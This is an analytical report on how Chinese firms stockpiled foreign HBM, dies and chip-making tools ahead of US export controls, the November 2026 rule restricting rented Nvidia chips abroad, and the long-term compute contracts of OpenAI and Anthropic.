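Chinese companies began stockpiling Samsung's HBM in early 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*. Buyers included Huawei, Tencent, start-ups and satellite makers. An unnamed source said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of 2024. Samsung had HBM to sell because it had failed to win orders from Western AI chipmakers, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

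The buyers had plenty of warning. US officials had signalled a ban for nine months before BIS announced it on 2 December 2024, and companies then had until 31 December to comply fully. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that last month. If memory takes roughly as long to make as dies, which take sixteen weeks, Samsung must have started or finished most of those stacks before BIS announced the rule.

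The published figures for these purchases count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 30% | China's share of Samsung's HBM sales, January to June 2024 |
| 7 million stacks | Samsung's deliveries to China in December 2024 |
| 11.4 million stacks | All of Samsung's direct deliveries to China, including the 7 million |
| 13 million stacks | Deliveries from all suppliers, including Samsung's 11.4 million |

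The 30% can't be converted into a number of stacks without Samsung's total sales, and it includes memory that went straight into chips. Grunewald and Akula report that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before December and that 7 million more followed, which makes 13 million from Samsung alone. Patel and colleagues' figures leave only 4.4 million from Samsung before December. Their total is also 13 million, so the two totals probably come from the same estimate, and Grunewald and Akula may have counted other suppliers' memory as Samsung's.

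More than half of the memory arrived in the final month. Seven million stacks are enough for 700,000 910Cs if one in five chips fails in packaging, so the gap between announcement and enforcement provided enough memory for nearly a year of Huawei's AI chip production at its 2025 rate. Grunewald and Akula want BIS to give as little notice as possible in future, even if that means acting before allied governments agree.

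Some memory kept arriving after the ban. The rule covered loose stacks but not memory already attached to a processor. Patel and colleagues allege that suppliers used this gap to ship Samsung memory on non-functional chips. Grunewald and Akula add that the memory was attached so loosely that buyers in China could easily remove it. Patel and colleagues thought this trade had stopped by September 2025, because the revenue of the companies they suspected had returned to normal, but they didn't rule out others.

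### Dies from TSMC

Huawei got around the 2020 ban on using TSMC by ordering through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. McGuire says TSMC made them in 2023 and 2024.

The memory purchases were legal until the ban took effect, but the die purchases broke US export rules from the start. Huawei had no announced deadline for the dies, but it could lose the supply whenever someone traced one back to it, so it had reason to take as many as TSMC would make.

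Huawei may still get other hardware from TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe that shell companies order network switches and data-centre processors there on its behalf, and that Huawei is stockpiling the networking equipment. Large AI systems need both kinds of part, and each one TSMC makes leaves SMIC, Huawei's foundry in China, more capacity for AI dies.

### Which part ran out first

A 910C contains two dies and eight stacks of memory. The older 910B contains one die and four stacks, so any mix of the two chips uses four stacks per die.

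| Stock | 910Cs if every package works | 910Cs if one package in five fails |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 million memory stacks | 1.63 million | 1.3 million |
| 10.4 million stacks, if Huawei received 80% | 1.3 million | 1.04 million |
| 2.9 million TSMC dies | 1.45 million | 1.16 million |

Other Chinese companies were also buying the memory, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of it went to Huawei. At any share below 89%, Huawei would have run out of memory before it ran out of TSMC dies. If it had received all the memory, it would have run out of dies first.

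China could get more dies from SMIC but had hardly any source of new HBM. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but estimated that Huawei would finish only 805,000 chips that year. They calculated that with enough memory for every die China could make, Huawei could produce over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. In trade talks with the United States, Chinese officials asked for looser controls on HBM but not for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines, which also suggests that memory was the scarcer input.

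SMIC's contribution is harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei made 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips needed 2 million to 2.2 million dies, or 2.5 million to 2.8 million if a fifth of the packages failed. The TSMC dies could have supplied them all. McGuire also suspects that SMIC made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C, because the 950 chips Huawei planned for 2026 have less processing power than the 910C.

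The 950's design fits that suspicion. Its two dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because it expected to rely much more on SMIC, where a large die is more likely to contain a defect. The 910C, made with stockpiled foreign dies, is therefore faster than the 950, which Huawei designed to replace it.

Forecasters struggled to predict even the current year's output. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans estimated 300,000 to 400,000. IDC later counted 812,000 Huawei cards, very close to Patel and colleagues' estimate. Anyone who looked only at China's own factories would have missed most of the chips that the stockpile made possible.

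### Forecast and output for 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that China would run out of foreign memory by the end of the year and of TSMC dies by about June 2026. Huawei would then depend on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips.

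Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is five times as high, at 1.5 million chips. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects the same number. In the table below, each group's computing power follows from Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents and its estimate that a 950 has half the arithmetic speed of an H100.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
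| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Remaining stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The forecast for chips with Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's 240,000. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and judged it unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei used it in the 950PR, which is meant for the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the whole prompt. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data. The 950PR has half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so it is much less useful for generating the answer.

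The stockpile also seems to have lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. Epoch AI subtracts about 7.6 million stacks for chips made in late 2024 and 2025 from Huawei's assumed 10.4 million, leaving 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 910Cs. If Huawei used the first 7.6 million over about fourteen months, the rest would have lasted until early June 2026 at the same pace. Smuggled memory may have saved another 1.5 million stacks for 2026, enough to extend the supply to late August.

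The earlier date could still be right if 13 million is the number of stacks bought, not the number in storage. Epoch AI treats them as purchases from the last few months of 2024. If they include everything China bought that year, Huawei had already put some of them into 910Bs. Patel and colleagues' production figures, with the same packaging losses, imply that Huawei would have used about 9.8 million of its 10.4 million stacks by the end of 2025.

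The Japan Times reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000 is well below the 910C target, as one would expect if memory ran low. But 1.6 million dies are enough for only 800,000 two-die chips, so either Huawei has since raised its plans a great deal or the figure of 1.5 million chips is too high.

Even so, the stockpile did much more for China than the rush for H20s. Huawei's share of the memory was enough for about 1.04 million 910Cs, with the computing power of roughly 820,000 H100s. Without those chips, China would have about 2 million H100-equivalents instead of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates. If China's computing power grows 2.5 times a year, that difference amounts to four and a half months, compared with about ten days gained from the early H20 purchases. The four and a half months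 are probably an overestimate, because some of the memory may not have been in working chips when ChinaTalk made its count, and Huawei could have switched to slower memory sooner without the stockpile. The 910C also performs worse in practice than its rated speed suggests.

### Chinese memory after the stockpile

Once Huawei runs out of foreign HBM, the number of chips with HBM it can make will depend on CXMT's progress. At the end of August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months.

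Only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' sources. CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation in tests. CXMT went ahead because Chinese AI chip makers couldn't get enough memory elsewhere, and HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume. Huawei ships HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. Forecasts for China's 2026 output had ranged from 2 million stacks (Patel and colleagues) to 7 million (Grunewald and Akula), and the higher forecast now looks far too optimistic.

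Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may also be too high for 2026. The 950DT was due only in the last quarter of the year. In September, Huawei was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). At that price, the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in almost $12 billion. Huawei expected to earn that much from all its AI chips in 2026, mostly from the 950PR, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026).

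Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents of AI computing power in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make just under a million in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output, which would have grown about fourfold.

The 1% figure leaves out chips with slower memory, which provide over two-fifths of Huawei's computing power in 2026. The figure would be higher if Huawei kept making them. It would also be higher if it measured memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a model. Epoch AI puts Huawei at 3.2% of Nvidia's output by that measure in 2028, again with Chinese HBM alone.

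The projection depends on CXMT expanding quickly. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI also assumes that it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, and that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

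Another memory stockpile would help Huawei less by 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and Nvidia's chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte as Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028, and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers that year, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

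### Chip-making tools

Chip-making tools, unlike stockpiled memory, can be used year after year. If CXMT's tools had made the 7 million memory stacks that Grunewald and Akula expected for 2026, that year's output would have equaled Samsung's December 2024 shipments, and the tools could have made as many again the next year.

Chinese chip makers have been able to buy equipment after a US rule restricts sales, as well as before. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment controls because their governments have controls of their own. Patel and colleagues report that those governments often take six months to match a new US rule, and sometimes never do. In the meantime, American suppliers have to stop selling, while Chinese chip makers take the US rule as a warning and rush to order years' worth of machines from Japan and the Netherlands.

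The purchases made suppliers more dependent on China. Patel and colleagues found that many key equipment makers got well over 40% of their revenue there. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker, got 45% of its revenue from China, according to Grunewald and Akula. Huawei bought almost no chip-making equipment in 2022, but Patel and colleagues put its spending at $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest customer.

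Chinese companies were also building factories that needed the machines immediately, so high sales to China don't prove stockpiling by themselves. CXMT is a clearer case because, according to Patel and colleagues, it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List and bought years' worth of tools in 2024. Grunewald and Akula report that BIS left CXMT off the list that December after Japan lobbied on behalf of Tokyo Electron. CXMT lost little by preparing for a listing that never came, since it could still use the machines to expand.

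According to an analysis cited by Grunewald and Akula, CXMT probably has enough equipment for its HBM production through 2026 or 2027, but would then have trouble raising output or moving to better memory. Its stock includes ASML's immersion lithography machines, which are less advanced than ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. ASML can still sell China some older immersion models. Chinese factories can make finer patterns with immersion machines by exposing each layer several times, but this slows production and causes more defects.

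CXMT's trouble with HBM3E shows that stockpiled machines also need complements, in this case the skill to use them well. The company has the equipment to make the memory but throws away or reworks most of what it produces. If it raised the usable share from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, the same machines would yield nearly three times as much usable memory. Unlike stored memory, which only gets older, stored equipment can therefore become more valuable as its owner learns to use it.

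Chip-making tools seem to have protected Huawei better. Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, despite the controls. But the controls limited the quality of those chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade, with about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC's best.

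Chinese companies may now be buying another kind of tool ahead of controls. Hybrid bonding joins layers of silicon through tiny copper pads, without solder, and Huawei plans to use it to stack processor dies. US rules don't cover most hybrid bonding equipment, but Grunewald and Akula want them to. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, and that Besi's total orders that quarter were more than double those of a year earlier. Huawei's plans could explain the increase even if buyers don't expect a ban.

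Governments can weaken a stockpile of chip-making tools even after delivery by cutting off spare parts and servicing, which stockpiled memory doesn't need. Grunewald and Akula urge the United States to press the Netherlands to ban servicing of every ASML lithography machine in China. Such a ban would reduce the value of machines that Chinese companies bought legally years earlier.

A ban on parts would need many countries to join. Patel and colleagues point out that suppliers in countries without controls, such as the Swiss company VAT Group, could keep shipping critical components to China. Chinese companies are also learning to build the machines. Huawei buys foreign equipment partly to take it apart and copy it, and set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, which has raised $2.8 billion. If SiCarrier can copy the spare parts as well, Huawei's stock of foreign machines will be harder to disable from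 abroad.

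## The November 2026 rush to rent chips outside China

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. They don't own these chips, so they lose access to them if the provider cuts them off. In November 2026, some were trying to reserve more of this capacity a week before a US rule restricted it.

### How Chinese companies came to rent

Since 17 November 2023, US rules have required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even to its subsidiaries in other countries. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied after the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but a Malaysian cloud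 company could buy them and rent them to the subsidiary.

ChinaTalk estimated the size of this business by listing known projects, including a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and sites used by Tencent and Alibaba across Southeast Asia. Exact chip counts exist for only a few, so ChinaTalk gave each project a range. It did the same for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, then raised the total to account for unreported sites. The median estimate was 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

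ChinaTalk's median estimate for rented chips is about 36% of the computing power it thinks China can use. The share could range from a quarter to a half if ChinaTalk's other estimates are held at their medians. If China's computing power grows 2.5 times a year, losing all the rented chips at once would set it back about six months (four to nine months across the range). The rented chips provide more computing power than the roughly 820,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei could build with its stockpiled memory.

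ChinaTalk published its estimate by April 2026, so the amount at stake in November was probably larger. If rented capacity grew at the world's rate, it would have reached about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by then. But China may also have more chips at home than ChinaTalk thought. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the restrictions. At the average power draw in Epoch AI's count, that would be over 2 million H100-equivalents, or considerably fewer if the figure includes cooling and other overheads. Either number is well above ChinaTalk's estimate of about 450,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

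ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use much of the rented capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The delay does seem to matter less than ChinaTalk suggests, since chips in a training run exchange most of their data with other chips in the same data centre.

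### From the August review to the rule

The first clear sign that Washington might act on remote access in 2026 came in the summer. In July, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high as the latest American systems. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips illegally and using others remotely through a party in Thailand. A few days later, the enforcement arm of BIS began listing the countries where Chinese companies rent such chips, according to a 7 August Bloomberg report cited in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

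Chinese companies had 104 days between that report and the rule taking effect, which was enough time to lease chips that were already running but not to build a data centre. Companies that followed US policy closely had a much earlier warning, because the Biden administration proposed in January 2024 that cloud providers identify their foreign customers.

There were also reasons to think no rule was coming. Renting was legal, and Stanciuc reports that the Commerce Department had shelved its draft rules, including one to limit sales to Malaysia and Thailand. BIS's powers had developed to control shipments of physical goods, so it was unclear whether the bureau could regulate cloud computing. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to give it that power, but the Senate had not.

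Signs of tighter limits on remote access to chips grew stronger in early November. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 7 November that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process, who said the department was finalising a remote-access rule.

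Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity abroad (republished in The Business Times as *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal*, 2026). The companies feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead Washington to tighten the rules. The report relied on three unnamed people, who said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity and that some companies had asked data centre operators about reserving it. Two of them said that smaller AI labs were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia.

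These people described no signed contracts. The quantity sought is unknown, and Chinese companies may have obtained no extra chips. The report cites fear of a new rule as the motive, so it is good evidence that the companies wanted to buy early, but it is not evidence of a stockpile.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, a week after the Reuters report. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen with a BIS rule before. Chinese companies therefore could not rely on the Commerce Department's shelved drafts as a sign that no rule was coming.

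### What the rule covers

The rule controls the chips in a data centre rather than the cloud service, perhaps because its drafters hoped to get around the doubts about BIS's powers. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. If a data centre already has its chips and later starts serving such customers on that scale, its owner or operator needs the licence.

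Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s or 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Chinese companies would have to spread a million H100-equivalents over more than 1,300 data centres to stay under it.

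Several small sites count as one if they form a single system that shares resources, balances workloads and copies data between locations. This makes it hard to train a large model on several small clusters. Running models for users is easier to divide, because one user's request doesn't depend on another's. However, if a provider automatically moved requests between sites, they might count as one site.

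A cluster just under the threshold could repeat the official training of DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million GPU-hours, in about five months. But V3 came out in December 2024, and a lab trying to match the best models of 2026 would probably need far more computing power.

The rule is more lenient toward existing customers than new ones. A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case and may approve some. Chips already in transit on 19 November can complete their journey under certain conditions. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the article by Nanos and colleagues, gives the deadline for this as 21 December.

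Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the government sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports the sale. An American cloud company can keep expanding in Johor, Malaysia, but it still needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power there to a Chinese company.

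Another exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. This could matter a good deal to a company such as ByteDance. If ByteDance runs recommender systems on chips in China, it could move that work to rented chips abroad and use the chips in China for language models.

The new restrictions may also leave a gap for chips inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The restrictions apply to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, not to chips that stay in the United States.

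### Why a reservation secures so little

A company that bought H800s before the 2023 ban could keep using them, but a company that rents chips can use them only while the provider can legally rent them to it. The table shows how the rule affects a Chinese company depending on what it had when the rule took effect, assuming it needs more than the threshold and the provider gets no licence.

| Held on 19 November 2026 | Until 17 February 2027 | After 17 February |
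|---|---|---|
| A reservation, with no service yet | No right to start | Nothing |
| A lease on chips still being shipped | The chips may arrive, but a new service needs a licence | Nothing above the threshold |
| A lease on chips already in use | Service can continue | The provider must reduce the service or risk losing future supply |
| Chips installed in China | No change | No change |
| A finished model | No change | No change |

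Most reservations made in the November rush fall into the first row. The 90-day period covers only data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November. A company that first called an operator on 12 November had one week to sign a contract and start using the chips. It could do this only if the operator had idle chips, which are rare when computing power is scarce.

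Even after a lease has begun, a provider may end it if it needs its chip supplier more than its Chinese tenant. Under the rule, a provider that keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence will "face future export restrictions". A growing cloud company needs a steady supply of new Nvidia chips, so it will usually give up a Chinese tenant to keep its supplier. A provider with no plans to expand has less to lose and might keep the tenant. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule contains contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, which gives cautious providers another reason to end them.

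Renting has an advantage over buying because the tenant doesn't pay the full price of the chips in advance. If supply stops, the landlord is left with the hardware and has to find another customer. The tenant saves money but loses the computing power that a stockpile is supposed to protect.

### What a company can do in 90 days

If providers kept a million H100-equivalents running for all 90 days, Chinese companies would get about as much computation as 250,000 H100s supply in a year. They would benefit after the 90 days only if they had used that computation to produce something they could keep.

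A trained model is the obvious choice, because its weights are a file that the company can copy to China and run on weaker chips. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export-control category for some model weights, but the government never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally removes the category.

The official training of DeepSeek-V3 took about 57 days on 2,048 H800s, so a similar run begun in late November would finish a month before the deadline. A company renting 10,000 H100s could use 21.6 million GPU-hours by then, nearly eight times what V3's official training needed. It could free the rented chips for training by serving its users from chips in China until February.

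Only a company with a model design and data ready can take full advantage of this, and V3's design took months of experiments. A lab that is still testing designs might do better to spend the 90 days on that, since it can keep the results too. Starting a training run that it can't finish by February would be risky, although it could save the partly trained model and continue in China if it had enough suitable chips there.

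Finishing one model early also doesn't replace a lost cluster. The company gets its next model on time or early, but then has less computing power for the one after that.

### The first effects

*Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that chip sellers have told smaller cloud companies they won't supply them if any of their capacity goes to Chinese companies. This is stricter than the rule, which would allow about 760 H100s' worth per data centre. A provider under this pressure might drop its Chinese customers well before February, and some of the 90 days would be lost.

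Nanos and colleagues collected other signs of a retreat in early December. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The server makers Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold.

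SemiAnalysis, where Nanos and colleagues work, has tracked $12.58 billion worth of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If all of it was rental contracts at $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, it would pay for about 240,000 H100s over three years, or 720,000 over one. Some of the business may involve non-Chinese customers, since the licence requirement for the five countries affects them too, and delayed projects may still go ahead. The figure is therefore a better measure of disruption to the cloud industry than of China's loss of computing power.

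Other companies will probably use most of the chips. If a million H100-equivalents moved from Chinese companies to everyone else, the others would have about 6% more computing power, which would put them roughly three weeks ahead of where they would otherwise be. The rule would then delay Chinese AI much more than AI progress worldwide. Servers stuck in warehouses or unfinished data centres would be lost to everyone until someone connected them.

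The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies are also clamping down on methods their Chinese rivals have long relied on, including distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Chinese lab that loses access to American models may have to collect or generate other training data, which takes time even if the lab has plenty of chips.

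Either restriction could therefore delay a model, as could an ordinary research problem. Existing leases remain legal until February, so the rule could have caused a delay in late November only by making a provider withdraw early or by blocking capacity that the lab was about to use. Limits on customers' use of a model are easier to connect with chips, because losing access to distillation doesn't reduce the number of requests a company can serve. But a company can also have to set limits because demand rises suddenly or because it moves chips from serving users to training before the deadline.

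Comparing companies would be the clearest way to separate the effects of the rule from those of the clampdown on distillation. A lab that trained on rented chips abroad but did little distillation should suffer mainly from the rule, while one that trained in China on the outputs of American models should suffer mainly from the clampdown. However, companies seldom publish enough about their chips or training data to be sorted this way.

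### What to look for by mid-2027

If all the rented capacity disappeared, China would still have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's count. Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 39% of that and have relied heavily on stockpiled foreign memory, so earlier purchases have already given China more to fall back on. It is less certain whether these chips can take over the work that companies did abroad. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training to China and run their models overseas. The hardest work would then fall to the chips in China, many of which are H20s and Ascends, poor substitutes for Nvidia's best.

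Models released in early 2027 will provide little evidence of whether earlier chip purchases helped, because labs can train them abroad before the deadline. Models released from about May onwards will be more informative, especially if their developers disclose which chips they used. If companies with large reserves in China, such as Tencent, keep to their previous pace while labs that mostly rented slow down, the earlier purchases will have helped. Each company should be compared with its own record, because Tencent also has more money and staff than a start-up.

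The price of an H200 server in mainland China had already roughly tripled in the year to October, before the rule. Another steep rise after February would suggest that companies didn't have enough chips in reserve to replace the ones they had rented.

Either government could make the comparison unreliable. BIS might grant enough licences for most of the rentals to continue, or Beijing might allow in the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, which would replace nearly three-fifths of the rented computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate.

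## Long-term computing contracts signed by AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic also rent their computing power, but no US rule stops them from renting more, and they sign contracts years ahead. Signed contracts for AI computing power total $1.57 trillion, including $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Much of that money will pay for chips that nobody has made yet, so the contracts protect the labs better against a price rise than against a halt in production.

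### The main commitments

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* and InterCapital list Anthropic's contracts, and the venture investor Tunguz lists OpenAI's, with estimates of some contract lengths. The table combines these lists with company announcements and later filings.

| Buyer and supplier | Date | Size | Length and delivery | Is the buyer bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Oracle | July 2025 | $300 billion, 4.5 gigawatts | About five years, $60 billion a year from 2027 | Not disclosed |
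| OpenAI, AMD | 6 October 2025 | 6 gigawatts | First gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, Broadcom | 13 October 2025 | 10 gigawatts | Late 2026 to 2029 | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion | About seven years (estimate) | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, Amazon | November 2025, later enlarged | $38 billion at first, about $140 billion now | First contract runs to 2031 | Not disclosed |
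| Anthropic, Microsoft | 18 November 2025 | $30 billion | Not disclosed | Yes, except for some undelivered capacity |
| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom | 6 April 2026 | 3.5 to 5 gigawatts | 2027 to 2031 | Yes, for a minimum payment to Google |
| Anthropic, Amazon | 20 April 2026 | Over $100 billion, up to 5 gigawatts | Ten years from 2026 | Yes, for a minimum payment |
| Anthropic, SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Either side can end the May agreements on 90 days' notice |
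| Meta, all suppliers | Various | $65.2 billion | Various | No contract listed as non-cancellable |

The $140 billion for Amazon is inferred. AIStockWire counts $248 billion of Amazon contracts with the two labs combined, of which Anthropic's share is a little over $100 billion.

Estimates of OpenAI's computing commitments differ because some include deals for chips that have no agreed price. PitchBook (2026) and Tunguz both put the total at over $1.15 trillion. Tunguz includes $350 billion for Broadcom's chips, although the companies disclosed no price. He also includes $100 billion for Nvidia, which is the amount Nvidia planned to invest in OpenAI, according to CIO Dive. Cloud contracts alone account for nearly all of AIStockWire's $730.4 billion total, which leaves almost nothing for the chip deals. OpenAI gave investors a figure of about $665 billion through 2030, according to Tech Newsday's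 *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks*.

Anthropic published much more detail in its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027 and $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. An amended filing in November raised Anthropic's total commitments to about $900.9 billion. About half of that, $451.2 billion, is rent on leases that had not started by the end of September, some of which depend on the landlord getting permits or financing.

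Anthropic's contracts are also more clearly binding than OpenAI's. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and says Anthropic could cancel part of another $218 billion. For $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts, neither OpenAI nor its suppliers have disclosed whether OpenAI can cancel.

### What a supplier does with a contract

Anthropic has take-or-pay contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, while most of its own customers can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Under a take-or-pay contract, the supplier gives up the chance to charge more if prices rise, but gets an income it can show to lenders. It can then use the loans to build data centres and order chips.

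One group of lenders financed chips for Anthropic without going through a cloud company. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that a company set up for the deal borrowed about $35 billion, bought Google's AI chips and now leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the guarantee as support for the chips' resale value. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for too little to cover the debt, Broadcom would make up part of the loss. Forkast puts Anthropic's total chip-lease debt of this kind at $71 billion.

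These arrangements leave the labs with almost no hardware of their own. OpenAI had no debt at the end of March 2026 and spent only $46 million on capital goods that quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. That would buy about 1,350 H100 chips at their release price.

Long-term computing contracts can increase the world's supply of chips, but how much depends on the makers of memory and dies, which also take advance orders.

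### From signature to working chips

Oracle's contract with OpenAI has already taken well over a year to deliver computing power. In July 2025 the companies announced 4.5 gigawatts of new capacity, on top of a data centre already under construction in Abilene, Texas. In their wider Stargate project, Oracle provides the hardware and software and OpenAI uses the computing power, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*.

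On 20 November 2026, sixteen months after the announcement, Oracle said that its latest sales of shares and bonds had completed the funding for its OpenAI contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The funding plan includes vendor financing, in which suppliers lend to their customer or let it pay later. Oracle evidently expected doubts, because it said in advance that any media report to the contrary would be wrong, according to Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*.

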